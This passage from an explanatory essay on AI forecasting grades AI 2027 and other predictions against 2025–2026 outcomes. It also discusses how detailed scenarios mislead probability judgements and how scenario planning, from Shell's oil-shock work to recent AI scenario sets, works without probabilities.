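The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team thought computing power was less informative than what AI could do with it, so it averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. That choice is defensible, but it lowers the grade by ten to twenty points.

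The time-horizon grade also depends on which prediction is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original timelines model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph the team had shared, which contained an error.

AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the team had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

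Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions held up. Coding agents became popular, while "personal assistant" agents struggled to find users. But the team admits that its description of how companies train their models was already true when it published. Other predictions were so vague that they were hard to get wrong. One reader objected that AI 2027 says companies will update their models "frequently" but doesn't give a number.

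The team used the grade to make new forecasts. In AI 2027, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, and this transition ends about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, and the transition would end in mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the end to mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Part of the improvement may come from the team no longer grading the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had fallen far short of.

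AI 2027's predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than its predictions for the months before. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the team saw no sign of this. The team also doubted that American companies had reached the security level it had predicted. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the American public's worry about AI would grow, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. AI 2027 was more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models, predicting about six months, compared with four months on one index.

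All these grades come from people whose reputations depend on the result, though they publish a spreadsheet so that others can check the numerical grades. Combined grades are also easy to misread. The blog Second Thoughts took a score of 80% to mean that AI companies' revenue was below the prediction. The AI 2027 side replied that revenue was ahead of the prediction, and that the score averaged revenue with valuation, which the team had earlier graded at 44% of the predicted pace. Naam thinks the team's forecasts now greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, but still calls many of such forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate".

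### The markers for the end of 2026

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Anthropic passed the revenue figure early. Its annualised revenue was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

Annualised revenue scales a short period's revenue up to a full year, so it can make a company look stronger than it is if its growth does not last. But *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic also took in $17 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion.

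The valuation is closer to the prediction. Anthropic sold shares in its November IPO at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading, 20% below the prediction with six weeks left.

The other two markers are harder to check. For AI 2027 to be on schedule, the 80% time horizon would need to reach about three working weeks by December, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. AI would also need to be making software research 1.9 times as fast.

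Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress for November, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, research speed had been well behind the scenario's schedule. The November estimate can be ahead even though 1.7 is lower than AI 2027's figure of 1.9, because overall progress also depends on computing power, so software research must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. The estimate relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check.

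Other forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. In late 2025, Redwood extended METR's trend and projected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that level in the first half of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's mid-January time-horizon forecast already looked too low by early March. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

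### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Many readers took AI 2027 seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and it described AI's progress year by year through 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* concludes that Daniel Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with a few exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

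Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, gave this verdict while introducing it to his readers. He gave an overall impression and did not score each prediction. Still, few people in 2021 wrote forecasts this specific, and the errors he lists are modest for a five-year forecast.

Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 more speculative than his first scenario, in which he mostly continued existing trends and considered how they would affect society. AI 2027 does the same for about two years, then describes AI taking over AI research, which has never happened before. He said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the first scenario did in 2025.

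### Forecasts by larger groups

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would do that year in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had worked in AI for a few years at most, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
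| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on three of the five benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

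They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. For questions like these, forecasters often use the Brier score. If p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

(p − o)²

The overall score is the average across questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The median forecasts for higher ratings on cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and AI autonomy were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three ratings went up, so the score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. One confident error can outweigh two reasonable answers, as the 30% forecast did here, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone.

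In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its own record on AI. On yes-or-no questions, its forecasters had done better than they would have by always answering 50% (a Brier score of 0.25), though not by a wide margin. Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because everyone does well on easy questions.

A forecasting record is harder to interpret when the predictions were made without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it has graded. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent if most of the predictions had seemed unlikely when they were made, but poor if most had seemed nearly certain.

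Professional forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

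People who make striking predictions in public have overestimated how fast AI would progress. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* scores 12 predictions about 2025. The only one that clearly came true was from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, who said AI would solve no more than four of a set of hard tasks. Among the others, Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and Dario Amodei had said it would write 90% of code within six months. Taylor warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such predictions, so her list can't show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic.

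### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Few people wrote down probabilities about AI decades ago, so the best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from politics. Tetlock and several colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise therefore helps with some long-range questions but not others, and nobody knows which kind AI timelines resemble.

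Old AI predictions have a discouraging record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A careful modern model could do better, since most of these predictions were single dates with little reasoning behind them. Cotra's model was careful, but within five years effective compute had grown far faster than she assumed.

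Until HLMI arrives, we can partly check forecasts by looking at how forecasters revise their dates. Someone who has weighed the evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The date in Grace's survey has moved earlier in every round, which suggests that respondents were slow to account for progress. Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later.

The most direct evidence on whether accuracy carries over comes from the AI Digest survey. Epoch compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that they had forecast 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but some people with late dates also expect rapid progress on benchmarks. They think that progress is weaker evidence that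 HLMI is close. This question is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, and a year of results can't settle it.

A forecaster can lose credibility quickly by getting the near future wrong. Suppose one person expects AI to take over AI research by 2028 and gives certain near-term markers an 80% chance of being met. Another expects it in 2045 and gives the same markers 60%. A reader who starts out trusting the two views equally should raise their trust in the first from 50% to only 57% if the markers are met, but lower it to 33% if they are missed. AI 2027's successful revenue forecast likewise adds only a little support for the earlier date, because a company can earn $81 billion a year whether AI takes over research in 2028 or 2045.

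## Can a detailed scenario have a probability?

A detailed scenario has a probability, but each added detail lowers it, so even the most plausible scenario anyone has written can be very unlikely to happen as written. Anthropic's revenue passed AI 2027's figure early, but for the whole scenario to come true, China would also have to steal an AI model in February 2027, the AIs would have to develop particular goals, and a committee would have to vote on whether to slow down.

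### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The chance that every step of a story happens is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

P(A₂ | A₁) is the chance of the second step if the first has happened. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Other combinations give:

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
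|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Critics sometimes make a scenario look less likely than it is by multiplying today's odds for each step. Later steps can become more likely once earlier ones have happened. For example, a large jump in the speed of research is much more likely once AI can do all of a company's coding than it seems today. Even with the right odds, the product is the probability of only one route to an outcome. AI could take over AI research without any theft, and the probability of that outcome is the sum over every route that leads to it.

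The conjunction rule is a simpler version of the formula: A and B together can't be more likely than B alone. People often judge the combination to be more likely when A looks like a cause of B.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this with forecasts for 1983. They gave one group a bare outcome and another group the same outcome with a possible cause, and asked both how likely it was. The first test used 245 students at the University of British Columbia. The others used 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. The average estimates (geometric means) were:

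| Outcome | Added event | Outcome alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

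The professionals rated the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when the scenario also included an invasion, although the two countries could have broken off relations for many other reasons.

No individual broke the rule in these tests, because each person saw only one version. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. If so, the lower estimate was the mistaken one, and reading the scenario helped.

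But people also make the error when they can compare both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error.

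The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors can disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many men out of 100, instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the blogger Jason Collins has some sympathy for this research but much less for Gigerenzer's wish to tear down the original findings. If Gigerenzer is right, forecasters might do better by asking how many of 1,000 simulated futures include an event. A timeline model can't break the conjunction rule, because every run that includes two events also includes each of them.

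Yudkowsky applied the finding to predictions about technology in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios will favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A delay to AI can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose ten unrelated obstacles, such as a war over Taiwan or a shortage of electricity, each have a 5% chance of holding AI back for several years. A story made of the most plausible events would include none of them, but the chance that at least one causes a delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

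### How the total passes 100%

Considering several stories instead of one doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which participants judged how likely various futures were for Canada and Japan, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying, and worked through stories of how each could come about. The stories tended to raise their estimates even for mutually exclusive outcomes, so the estimates added up to more than 100%.

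The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and take other views seriously. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit. The investment research site CXO Advisory lists the effect among the book's lessons as the danger of being open-minded. Foxes were still the better forecasters overall. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised foxes, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

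Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, had proposed an explanation in 1994 that they called support theory. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how somebody describes it. If s(A) is the support a person finds for A, and s(B) the support for the alternative, the person's probability for A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

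Listing the ways an outcome could happen, or "unpacking" it, usually makes the outcome seem more likely because the list brings neglected possibilities to mind. For example, "AI progress stalls" seems more likely when it is written as "AI progress stalls because of a war, a chip shortage, a recession or something else".

Suppose a planner considers three futures whose support is 3, 4 and 3 when each is fully described. Their probabilities should be 30%, 40% and 30%. But while judging one future, the planner thinks of the other two only as "anything else", which reduces their support by 30%. The first and third futures then each get 3 / (3 + 0.7 × 7), or 38%, and the second gets 4 / (4 + 0.7 × 6), or 49%, so the three probabilities add up to 125%.

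Scaling the probabilities down so that they sum to 100% gives nearly the right answer here, but only because the planner treated all three futures alike. A planner who has read a vivid account of one future and a single line about each of the others will still overestimate the probability of the first after scaling.

### Why write the story anyway?

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

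Lifland defends AI 2027 on similar grounds. He told AXRP that a specific scenario is worth writing, even if it is improbable, because others can build on it and say which parts they disagree with. Anyone who agrees with the story can also use it to decide what to work on first.

Writing in detail also exposes assumptions that an author could otherwise leave unstated. The AI 2027 team had to choose goals for their fictional AIs, so they wrote out the possibilities, and the list grew into one of the supporting forecasts. When they had trouble writing a good ending, they saw how much a good ending depended on making AI safe quickly.

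Specific claims are easier to check, too. The team could grade AI 2027 against revenue figures and test scores only because it contained numbers. Readers can also notice sooner when events differ from the scenario, though they must then decide whether the detail it got wrong mattered.

A story can also be one sample from a distribution of futures. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody should expect it, because a typical sequence has about 40 tails. An author who picks the most likely event at every step writes the equivalent of 100 heads. A more typical story contains surprises. Each particular surprise is improbable, and critics can attack it, as Lifland pointed out.

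A single scenario sampled from the possible futures can't show how much those futures vary. A reader would need many scenarios, written by the same method, to learn which features recur. AI 2027's two endings don't help much with this, because they weren't picked at random.

Lifland also likes stories because they are more compelling than abstract arguments and make the subject feel more real. That is a good reason to write one for a wide audience, but the same effect worried Tversky and Kahneman, who thought scenarios often provide an "illusory insight". A reader who finishes AI 2027 expecting AI sooner than before should be able to name the argument or evidence that changed their mind. If they can point only to how well the events fit together, they may be making the mistake the forecasters made in Istanbul.

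### Three scenarios that cover every outcome

Forecasters who want usable probabilities can replace a single detailed scenario with broad categories. If every possible future belongs to exactly one category, the probabilities must add up to 100%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, did this for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

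| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews but few new ideas | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work done in months or days |
| Robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

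The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional could in 2025.

The question was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation.) Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, later used the same scenarios with other groups, between October 2025 and February 2026. The average answers were:

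| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's experts, June 2025 (preliminary) | 29.8% | 47.9% | 22.3% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Murphy and colleagues reported that the panel gave, on average, 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. Because the categories don't overlap, their probabilities can be added, and the economists gave a total of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's numbers added up to 100% and contacted people whose answers were inconsistent.

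The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. Among people who work on AI in industry or policy, a quarter gave the slow scenario 16.5% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario between 17% and 60%, the moderate one between 32% and 65%, and the rapid one between 7% and 20%. Across all the panel's questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

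The two sets of results aren't fully independent either. Karger and colleagues showed their respondents the earlier panel's averages alongside the question, which may have moved their answers closer to those averages.

### Shares of votes are not probabilities

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But they had asked experts what share of panelists would choose that scenario, not how likely it was. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of victory.

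Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will reach the rapid level. The expert also thinks 80% of future panelists would choose "rapid" if it did, and 10% would choose "rapid" even if AI fell short. The expert should then expect 17% of panelists to choose "rapid" (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%). This is higher than the expert's 10% probability because the panelists would disagree about the outcome.

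An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised this problem in November 2025. One of the report's authors first defended the original presentation, but the Institute changed it after titotal also took up the issue. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. Karger and colleagues still call their figures probabilities, although they told respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts as well as uncertainty about AI. Their 14% is therefore only a rough guide to how likely the economists think rapid progress is.

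The same essay objects that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. It has household robots by the end of 2030, but Metaculus forecasters didn't expect them until mid-2032. Respondents also had no option for a future in which AI barely improves. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers such a future, since slow is the closest of the three scenarios, and that more options would have lengthened the survey. Some people thought AI had already reached the slow level.

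The author is right that the categories cover everything. Each scenario is a detailed story that is very unlikely to come true in every detail, but the words "best matching" make it a category containing every future closer to it than to the other two. Support theory, however, partly justifies the essay's complaint. A separate scenario in which progress stops would probably have reminded respondents of ways that could happen, and so raised the total probability they gave to slow progress or less. Making the answers add up to 100% doesn't remove this bias.

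The three scenarios also combine abilities that may develop at different speeds. If AI surpasses every freelance programmer but still can't work in an unfamiliar kitchen, it matches the "rapid" scenario in programming and the "slow" one in physical work, and panelists will have to decide which matters more. After the vote, nobody will be able to tell from the percentages alone which kind of progress the experts misjudged.

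A single scale avoids some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. In spring 2026 the experts gave average probabilities of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans), which leaves 30% for all lower levels. Among experts who had also answered the previous summer, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale makes such changes easy to follow, but it describes even less of what AI would do.

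Categories can still help people think about consequences. The economists' median forecast for annual American economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall, and 3.5% if AI made rapid progress by 2030. AI 2027 alone doesn't provide such a comparison. But a ministry needs a sequence of events to find out where its plan would fail, and a growth rate doesn't show whether a theft, a strike or a new law would come first.

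## How does scenario planning work without probabilities?

Scenario planners check how well a plan would work in several contrasting futures, usually without saying how likely each one is. Pierre Wack ran the scenario work at the oil company Shell that made the method famous. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts fail when the world changes, which is when a company most needs them.

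### From nuclear war to oil

SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that most people credit the method to Herman Kahn, who joined RAND in 1947. Kahn planned for nuclear war, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that he needed theory because nobody had experience of such a war. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in 1961, recommends making scenarios plausible but warns against including only the most probable events, since real history can look implausible even afterwards.

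In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, took part in an exercise at Kahn's institute that looked ahead to 2000. According to Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, the aim was to test whether growth could go on for ever.

Wack's first trial, at Shell's French company, had two main uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might or might not open up its oil market. Combining these gave four futures, but they didn't help anyone decide what to do because they led only to simple, conflicting strategies. In 1971 Wack's team wrote four futures for the whole company and had the same problem. Shell's managers didn't object to the numbers but couldn't act on them.

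A two-by-two grid like the French one is now the default method. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits it to Wack and says most practitioners unfortunately don't know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. Wack thought such exercises were useful for understanding a situation but not for making decisions.

His next step was closer to forecasting. The team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both large reserves and enough uses for the money. The team concluded that producers would eventually limit output and prices would rise.

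In September 1972, Shell's planning team presented six futures to the company's top managers. In three of them, an oil shock came in 1975, when the oil companies' agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other three had no shock, and the team included them mainly to show how much would have to go right to avoid one. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to use up their reserves, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity.

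By 1973 the team was certain the shock would come, and unsure only of its date, its size and how people would react. It kept two "phantom" futures, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. So the best-known success of planning without probabilities involved a very confident prediction.

### How much did Shell foresee?

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to some countries. Shell (2013) describes the episode as a triumph for its scenario team, whose work had left managers "mentally prepared for the worst".

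Madureira (2014) credits Shell's planners with foreseeing an oil disruption but not its date or size. They thought it might start from 1975 and expected oil to double to about $5 a barrel by then, but the price quadrupled. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in Shell's scenarios of January 1973 was $6.15, in a future called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, recalls having earlier given the company's chairman a best guess of $10 to $12, and says the real increase was in line with that. If his memory is right, his forecast was closer to the actual price than any of the scenarios.

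Scenarios weren't necessary to foresee the shock, either. Madureira describes how James Akins, a US State Department official, reached much the same conclusion from recent history and his knowledge of Arab governments. Studying what the producers wanted may have helped Shell more than writing several scenarios did.

It is also unclear how much the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 set. He thought the 1973 set worked much better, but the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. He also said the scenarios led Shell to prepare for a deeper economic decline than it otherwise would have. Jefferson, however, remembers the company's economic estimates in January 1974 as too optimistic. Both could be true if Shell started out very optimistic.

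Some of the scenario work led to losses. One of the 1971 scenarios had much more coal and nuclear power, and it contributed to Shell's decision to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business, in 1973. Shell later decided that the reactor could not be built at a profit, and Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981.

Andersson writes of the "mythologization" of scenarios by Wack's disciple Peter Schwartz, who founded the consultancy Global Business Network with Wack and a colleague in 1988. People remember the 1973 case because it went well. Decades later, Shell's chief executive admitted that the company had foreseen a pandemic but misjudged the economic danger, according to E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*.

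### The usual procedure

Suppose a ministry wants to prepare for advanced AI. In the common version of the method, its planners would go through six steps:

1. They name the decision, which here is how to spend a fixed budget over the next five years.
2. They list the forces that could affect the result and separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. Wack's example of something settled was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream all but certain days before it arrives. Data centres already under construction are a rough equivalent for AI.
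3. They choose the two uncertain forces that matter most. The ministry picks the date when AI can take over AI research, and whether a few companies or many have the best systems.
4. They take two extremes of each force and write a story for each of the four combinations.
5. They test every plan in every story.
6. They choose warning signs that would show which story is coming true.

For the fifth step, the ministry's staff might give three plans these made-up scores out of ten:

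| Plan | Early, few companies | Early, many companies | Late, few companies | Late, many companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent technical staff | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| University department | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The ministry can learn from this table without assigning any probabilities. The university department would be nearly useless if AI came early, so anyone who favours it should think about what else the ministry would need in that case. The number of companies never changes the ranking of the three plans, so it was a poor axis for this decision. The planners should try another, such as whether governments restrict AI.

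Planners often choose the axes before they have any plans to test, so they can easily make this mistake. Even a well-chosen pair of axes leaves out every other uncertainty.

### From four futures to 15 million

Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of possible scenarios by the number of values it can take, so there are soon too many to write. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, thinks people can reason directly about four to six uncertainties at most.

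It gives the example of a paper by Hua and Belfield on whether EU competition law would still be enforceable as AI develops. They considered three possibilities each for which inputs matter most for AI, how fast it develops, what it can do and how many organisations are developing it. They also distinguished six kinds of developers and relationships between them. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 possible futures.

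Hua and Belfield avoided the problem by examining each uncertainty separately, but this misses interactions between them. For instance, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five if making it safe is difficult, but prefer five if it is easy.

Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 uncertainties and 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 futures. A committee can't discuss them all, since spending one minute on each would take almost 29 years without a break. A computer could test a plan in that many futures if somebody supplied a model of how each would unfold.

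Morphological analysis reduces the number of possible futures by removing combinations that don't fit together. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used it with nine yes-or-no questions about AI, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. These questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers, each describing one future. The researchers looked mainly at pairs and triplets of answers, which is much less work than judging all 512 futures. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the futures, or 128, because the other seven questions can have any answers. The researchers then grouped the remaining futures into about ten types.

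The Centre decided against giving its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. But it had already ruled out some futures as unlikely. For example, it dropped those in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry without AI that can automate research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as such a high priority in that case. This judgement is much rougher than a percentage, and readers can't tell how confident the researchers were in it.

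The Centre also left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because such futures are unlikely. This is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to restrict such models, since the case against restrictions depends on those futures.

Kilian and colleagues relied on likelihood more openly. They asked experts to forecast each of the 14 uncertainties, then used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. For example, one group of experts might expect fast progress and weak international rules, and another the opposite. The scenarios summarize expert opinion well, but as Convergence Analysis points out, they can be only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. Planners who turned to scenarios because they distrusted expert forecasts would still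 be relying on those forecasts.

### How AI scenario sets differ

In 2023 the economist Korinek described three scenarios that differ in a single uncertainty, the time until AGI. AGI arrives in about five years in the first and about 20 years in the second, while business continues as usual in the third. The first date, about 2028, is close to Kokotajlo's recent forecasts, and the second, about 2043, is close to the 2042 date for HLMI from Grace's latest survey, although the milestones differ. These scenarios resemble a timeline forecast without the probabilities. They are easy to understand, but they can't show how a plan would fare if AGI came early and only one country had it.

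Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also uses a single uncertainty, how hard it will be to make AI safe, and considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures. Convergence Analysis describes how these futures lead to a plan. Anthropic develops methods for making AI safer and methods for finding out how safe it is. In the optimistic future, the first kind of method works and the second kind proves that it does. In the pessimistic future, the first kind fails, and Anthropic can use the second to convince others that the problem can't be solved. Both kinds of research are useful in all three futures.

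The Centre for Future Generations' set is much more detailed. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios with alternative endings, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off. Some run into the early 2030s. They chart the scenarios by the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is, but say that neither axis is precisely defined. They emphasise to policymakers the gaps in international coordination, new safety risks and the consequences of a few organisations controlling advanced AI.

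The alternative endings are useful for testing policies because they share a beginning. In the plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and in 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI becomes cheap, local and mostly harmless. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. A government that considered only the first ending might spend nothing on cyber defence.

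The Centre says the UK government's AI scenarios also used morphological analysis. They look ahead to 2030, as do the OECD scenarios used in the International AI Safety Report 2026. That horizon suits a government making its next budget, but anyone who expects the most disruptive changes in the 2030s or later would need scenarios that look further ahead.

Scenario sets like these also go out of date. In the Centre's plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026 and money for AI dries up. By November 2026 the opposite seemed to be happening, judging by Anthropic's IPO and METR's investigation of the company. The Centre's RE-Bench numbers could have served as an earlier warning. It expected a score of at most about 1 by the end of 2025 in the plateau scenario and 1.21 in the take-off scenario. The actual score was 1.13, closer to the take-off figure.

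One high test score isn't enough to abandon a scenario in which AI progress plateaus, because progress could still stall later. A forecaster would lower the probability of a plateau and say by how much. Planners who haven't assigned probabilities can only keep the scenario or drop it, and they have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to drop it. Wack's team faced the same choice in 1973 and dropped all three scenarios that had no oil shock.

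### Does it improve decisions?

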